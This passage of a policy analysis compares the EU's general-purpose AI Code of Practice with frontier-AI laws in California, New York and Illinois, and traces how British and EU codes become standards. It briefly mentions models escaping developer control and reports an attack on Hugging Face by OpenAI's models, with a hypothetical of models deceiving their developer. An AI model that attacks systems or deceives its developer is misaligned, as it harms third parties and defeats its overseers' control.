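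|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary | Published, with justified redactions | Published | Published |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers that the company sets | The company describes its own | The company describes its own | The company assesses risk under its own framework |
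| External assessment | Outside model evaluators, with two exceptions | The company describes its approach | No annual audit | Annual compliance audit |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Security | Minimum attacker and a list of protections | The company describes its practices | Part of the published framework | Part of the published framework |
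| Whistleblowers | Mostly left to existing EU law | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel | No separate section | Protection and confidential channels |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three states' rules resemble the Code more in their headings than in the details it added to earlier practice. None of the states appears to have adopted the Code's minimum standard for which attackers security must withstand, its outside model evaluations or its graduated deadlines for reporting incidents.

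California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition omits harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the Code requires developers to assess. The July version of the bill covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack. The final text covers only attacks that a model carries out largely on its own, so it may not cover a criminal gang's use of a model as a tool.

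**External assessment.** California requires developers to describe their approach to using third-party assessors and to state in each model's report how far those assessors were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it used none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. These audits check whether a company meets its obligations, whereas the Code's evaluators test what a model can do. Illinois could also have taken the idea of audits from California, where legislators considered them in 2024 and again in 2025, rather than from the EU.

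**Incidents.** New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was already in the bill its legislature passed before the Code was final. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the deadline as a marked departure from California. Illinois chose the same period, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor. These deadlines look stricter than most of the Code's, but they may cover fewer events. In California, the theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, whereas under the Code theft alone starts a five-day deadline. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would probably not have met California's definition unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

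California is stricter than the Code on models that a company uses internally before release. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The Code ties its full report to the model's release. European drafters could adopt California's rule if they wanted to close that gap in 2027.

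SB 53 protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Prović writes that earlier drafts of the Code had whistleblower provisions, but that the final text refers to an EU directive that probably does not protect staff in the United States. CSET notes that the final text also gives a promise not to retaliate as an example of a healthy risk culture.

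Shared sources explain the content of the American laws better than copying from the Code does. Companies' frameworks, the Seoul commitments and SB 1047 account for the main headings, and the AI Act had some influence on California's discussion of which models to cover. The Code's drafts may also have had a small influence, but the laws lack the features that would identify it.

### Companies as carriers

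The Code could still affect safety outside the EU through the companies that signed it. CSET argues that a developer is unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, because training a model with more than 10^25 operations costs so much. If the Code led a company to train its model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, users in Chicago would get the same model.

This argument is strongest for safeguards trained into the model and for the security of its parameters, and weaker for filters, access rules and reports, which a company can vary by country. A developer can also release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, as some providers have threatened to do. CSET adds that companies may develop their own measures instead, which would limit the chapter's role as a global standard.

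Direct evidence about companies' conduct is scarce. Daws reported OpenAI's account of how its work fits the Code, but that account does not show that OpenAI changed any of its practices, in Europe or elsewhere. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Much of a signatory's compliance with the Code may likewise consist of practices it followed before the Code existed.

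A company framework that cited both the Code and SB 53 would be better evidence, particularly if it recorded which procedures were new. Companies have good reason to write a single framework for both, because they could send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted version on their websites for California. This would save work and reduce the risk of making contradictory promises.

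California's SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its published framework. If a company wrote the Code's measures into that framework, for example by promising outside evaluation of every new frontier model, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million each time the company failed to deliver. The European Commission could not fine the company merely for breaking such a promise. A cautious legal department may therefore keep the Code's stricter promises out of anything it publishes in California.

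### Other countries

The main Asian laws offer little evidence that the Code influenced them, mostly because they were passed before it was final. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, when the Code was an early draft. The act leaves important details to a government decree, which officials completed after the Code came out. They could have drawn on the Code, but they used ordinary ministerial rule-making. Japan's AI law of May 2025 also predates the final Code, and it sets no fines.

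Chinese government agencies issued their rules on generative AI services in 2023, before the Code. In September 2025, two months after the Code, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI safety framework. Both the framework and the Code cover loss of control, but an international expert report on AI safety had already discussed that risk in January 2025, so the timing and shared subject are not enough to show that the Code influenced the framework.

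The British government had already delayed its planned frontier AI bill when Prović wrote in July 2025. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before any such bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain does not yet have a text to compare with the Code.

The Commission may have more success through diplomacy. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Code already lists incident deadlines and security measures that negotiators could use.

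### Has anyone copied the drafting method?

Prović suggested that the Code's process could be a more accessible and legitimate alternative to traditional standard-setting, and Chatham House called it a playbook. But no government outside the EU appears to have had independent experts write a code that helps companies show they comply with a law.

The closest parallel is California's expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Governor Gavin Newsom turned to them in the same weeks that the AI Office was starting work with its chairs, so neither side had a finished example to copy. The Californian experts also had a different task from the chairs, because they recommended principles, while elected legislators wrote the rules and could reject the advice.

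The legislators rejected some of the report's advice. The report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models, but the legislators adopted a revenue threshold of $500 million. The report also stressed independent evaluation, but they dropped the audits. When legislators are free to reject advice, experts have less control over the result than the Code's chairs had, but voters can see who made the final choice.

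In SB 53, California's legislators looked to standards and industry consensus for the technical detail. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not name expert-drafted codes. It gives consensus texts only a weak role, since it does not select a standard, require a company to follow one or give a legal benefit to a company that does. A company could cite the Code as best practice, though the Code is not the product of an industry consensus.

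The Code also cannot replace California's rules on incident reports. The state may accept a substitute only if it is a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent. New York also lets officials approve federal alternatives.

California left most of the detail to the companies. Anthropic praised this in its letter of support, contrasting disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. New York gave rule-making power to a new office in its financial regulator, so officials may write the detail there. Illinois will rely partly on auditors, who need criteria to audit against. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors were still at an early stage. Illinois will need these standards before 2028 and could turn to a standards body, a group of experts or the audit firms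 to develop them.

The federal government will have to choose a drafting method sooner. Six companies, including Meta, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They made these commitments in a voluntary accord signed with the White House in September, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Four months is far too short for a consensus process like the one that produced EN 18286, so a small group will almost certainly have to write the standards. It matters whether its members are officials, company staff or independent experts. Even if they are independent experts, the deadline would be enough to explain the choice, since the administration has opposed the Code and is unlikely to have taken it as a model.

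## Codes that become standards, and other combinations of the two

The AI Act treats the Code as temporary. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators expected standards to follow codes. The wait could be long, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission's decision to test the Code first could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, five years after the Code was published.

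### What would happen to the Code

The Act is vague about when a standard takes over from the Code. "Published" could mean the day the standards bodies issue the text or the day the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after it was adopted. If the earlier date counted, signatories could lose the Code's legal support before the standard provided any, so the later date is the more sensible reading.

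A standard on a single subject, such as model security, would cause another difficulty because Article 55(2), read literally, would then stop providers from relying on the Code for any systemic-risk duty, including evaluations and incident reports. But the article's next sentence, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". It would be odd if a standard ended the Code's role for duties the standard did not cover. The Commission could remove the doubt in its guidelines before it requests any standard.

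The Act does not cancel companies' signatures when a standard is published. A signatory could keep following the Code and offer it to the AI Office as an adequate alternative, much as Meta has to offer its own methods today. Most legal departments would probably switch to the standard, though, because only the standard would require the Office to disprove conformity.

The Code's concrete measures would then survive only if the standard contained them. Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", but the Act does not direct standards committees to build on codes. Protections against model theft would have a good chance of being included because companies want them anyway. External evaluation would be the most likely to be left out, because companies resisted it in 2025 and its basis in the Act is disputed.

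A standard that omitted external evaluation would do more harm than a code that omitted it. A company that had tested its model only in-house could claim the presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to prove that this testing was not enough. The Commission checks finished standards against its standardisation request, so it could reduce the risk by listing the Code's main measures in the request as a minimum. It would still have to show that each measure had a basis in the Act.

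*The AI Act's GPAI Code* questions whether the handover is desirable, suggesting that a robust and regularly updated code "may prove more progressive than a standardization framework" that struggles to keep up. This argument depends on regular updates, which the Code has not yet had, and it is weaker for subjects that change slowly, such as incident reporting. The Commission could therefore request standards for those subjects and keep the rest in a code, provided it adopts the narrower reading of Article 55(2).

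### A British code that became a European standard

The UK has already turned a code on AI into a standard. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and applies to any organisation that develops or runs AI systems. The government planned from the start to take it to ETSI, one of the three recognised European standards bodies.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | The government consults on its proposals |
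| 31 January 2025 | It publishes the final code |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification based on the code |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | The draft European standard goes through ETSI's approval procedure |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the standard, EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The technical specification, a lighter type of document that ETSI can issue before a full standard, took 74 days. The European standard came just over ten months after the code. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) says national standards organisations approved the standard by vote. The whole process took almost 19 months from the start of the British consultation, compared with almost 41 months for EN 18286.

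Part of that difference comes from the standards' legal roles. EN 304 223 has no annex linking its clauses to the AI Act and does not give companies a presumption of conformity, so it did not need the Commission's legal checks and companies had less reason to fight over the wording.

The UK government made the larger changes to the text before ETSI received it. After the consultation, it added a principle on disposing of data and models, and recognised two more groups: "data custodians", who control the data a system uses, and "affected entities". ETSI kept all 13 principles and almost every provision word for word.

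| Passage | British code | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | Employees and "UK consumers" | Employees and "consumers" |
| Data protection | Refers readers to the UK regulator's guidance | General reminder that duties may apply |
| Developers and operators | No link to EU law | Notes on when they count as providers or deployers under the AI Act |
| Log of changes to a model's instructions | Developers "may" share it | Developers "can" share it |
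| Independent security testers | Recommended | Recommended |
| Examples of which organisations the text covers | Included | Removed |

The light editing left some slips. One definition in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code". Two new cross-references also seem to be swapped. The one for details on securing data points to the clause on supply chains, and the one for rules on open-source models points to the clause on infrastructure.

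The committee and the national votes therefore did not weaken the British code, which is evidence against the view that consensus always removes concrete measures. But the code contained little that anyone would want to weaken. Its provisions set no numerical limits, and where model weights could be confidential, they call only for "proportionate protections". The code recommends outside security testers without requiring them. The government's approach was also popular, with 80% of respondents supporting it and 11% opposing it, according to *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a presentation by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The EU Code's safety chapter would be a much harder test of whether consensus preserves concrete measures.

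The British drafters also made the conversion easy by using the standards bodies' "shall" and "should" and supplying a guide to implementing the code. The EU's experts could prepare their next text the same way with little effort.

In return, the government gave up some control. It promised to update its code to mirror the standard, and in January *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, said the update would come soon. Once the two texts match, if the government wants to tighten a provision, it will have to persuade ETSI to change the standard too or let the texts diverge.

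### The EU's second code

The EU has meanwhile used a code of practice again, this time for Article 50 of the AI Act. The article requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it, and requires companies that use such systems to label deepfakes and some AI-written texts. The Act provides for codes to cover these duties but does not say that a harmonised standard will replace the codes.

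The AI Office again had independent experts write the text, six this time instead of thirteen. It was selecting the chairs in October 2025, and the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) gives the final text's publication date as 10 June 2026, about eight months later. The first Code took just over nine months from its opening plenary to publication.

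The second code also gave companies more time to prepare. Its final text was available more than seven weeks before the duties applied on 2 August 2026, compared with about three weeks for the first code in 2025. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave its favourable opinion on 8 July and the AI Board on 9 July, over three weeks before the deadline, whereas the assessment of the first code came one day before. Even so, legislators gave providers whose systems were already on the market four extra months to comply with the marking duty, according to EUR-Lex.

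The most useful change was wider access to meetings. For the first Code, only model providers were invited to the early workshops with the chairs. The European Commission says that this time it invited all participants, and observers who did not meet the entry criteria, to the plenaries, working groups and technical workshops. If it did, the Office corrected one of the first process's main faults without losing time.

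The Office also let companies sign only one section of the text, which has a section for providers and another for companies that use the systems. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for users. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the providers' section, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the first Code.

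These numbers are weak evidence of whether the second code is better than the first, because far more organisations can sign it. Its signatories include marketing agencies, Greek news sites and the National Bank of Romania, and about half of those listed in July were small, recently founded companies. Some firms in the providers' section sell marking tools and have no legal duty to mark anything.

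Meta's signature suggests that the company objects to particular duties rather than to expert-drafted codes as such. Marking images is a narrower task than managing systemic risk, and refusing to sign the marking code may also be less convenient, because a company that uses its own method has to satisfy different national authorities, each of which assesses it individually. Only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

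### Three ways to combine them

A government designing rules for frontier AI could combine the two methods in at least three ways.

| | Experts draft, a standards body ratifies later | A regulator issues a code that expires | The law sets outcomes, standards set methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usable rules in about a year | Almost 17 months for Ofcom's first codes | Slow, since companies must wait for the standard |
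| Concreteness | High at first, at risk during ratification | High if the regulator has the expertise | High only where someone can measure the outcome |
| Capture | Two rounds of lobbying | Lobbying of the regulator and the minister | Companies help write the tests they must pass |
| Legitimacy | Weak at first, with wider participation later | Parliament can reject the text | Strong for outcomes, weaker for methods |
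| Review | Few checks before ratification | Parliament, then the courts | Formal objections and the courts |

Ratification by a standards body can work quickly when the first text is uncontroversial, as the British example shows. It also avoids the worst problem of the high-risk standards, because companies have a code to follow while the committee works. CEN and CENELEC moved part of the way towards this approach when they gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts.

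The weakness of turning a code into a standard is that companies get a second chance to remove a measure they failed to stop the first time. Any weakening would at least be easier to see, because anyone could compare the standard with the published code. A government could also require the committee to explain publicly why it dropped or weakened a measure. The code should remain in force until the government has accepted the standard, so that nobody gains by stalling the committee.

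Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes codes for online platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023. It consults the public and sends a draft to the responsible minister, who lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject the draft but cannot amend it. The first codes, on illegal content, took effect on 17 March 2025, almost 17 months after the Act became law.

Ofcom's codes have more legal force than the EU's Code. A platform that takes the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duty, although it may choose other measures if it can show that they work. Some measures are specific, such as checking uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material. Because Ofcom is a public body, people affected by a code can ask a court to review whether Ofcom acted lawfully. A political weakness is that the minister can order changes to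 a draft, for reasons such as national security, before Parliament sees it.

These codes have no expiry date, so a government would have to add one. An expiry date would counter ossification because the old text would lapse if nobody acted, and Parliament would regularly have to consider whether the rules still made sense. But a fixed date gives leverage to anyone who would prefer no code. If the replacement were late, companies would have no recognised way to comply, and legislators might postpone the duties, as they did when the high-risk standards were late. It would be safer for the expiry date to trigger rules that the regulator had already prepared. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the new code on time.

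This design suits a country whose regulator can hire people who understand frontier models. The EU's AI Office is small and would struggle to write a safety chapter without outside experts. It could still ask experts for a draft, take responsibility for the text, and submit it to Parliament.

**The law can set outcomes and leave methods to standards.** Bisconti and Galisai describe this as the logic of EU product law, in which legislation sets the essential results and standards specify repeatable ways to show that a product achieves them. In principle it is the most democratic of the three, because elected legislators decide how much protection the public gets, while engineers decide only how to test for it.

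The AI Act shows how easily this division breaks down. It requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining it, so whoever writes the method also decides how much security is enough. The European Ombudsman notes that even the standards for high-risk systems involve "broader discretionary choices" about protecting safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical choices. The problem is worse for frontier models because there is no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities.

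Where thresholds are unknown, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require developers to release a system to more and more users in stages, watching for early signs of harm at each stage. It could also require them to test the system against a regularly updated library of realistic attacks. A committee could describe these sensible methods precisely, but legislators or a regulator would still have to decide when a developer must stop a release.

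The third design is more promising for preventing model theft. Legislators could require frontier developers to withstand a defined attacker, like the one in the Code's glossary, and let a standard specify the protections. The budget and skills in that definition would have to rise as AI made hacking cheaper, but legislators could delegate that one change to the Commission and keep a right to veto it.
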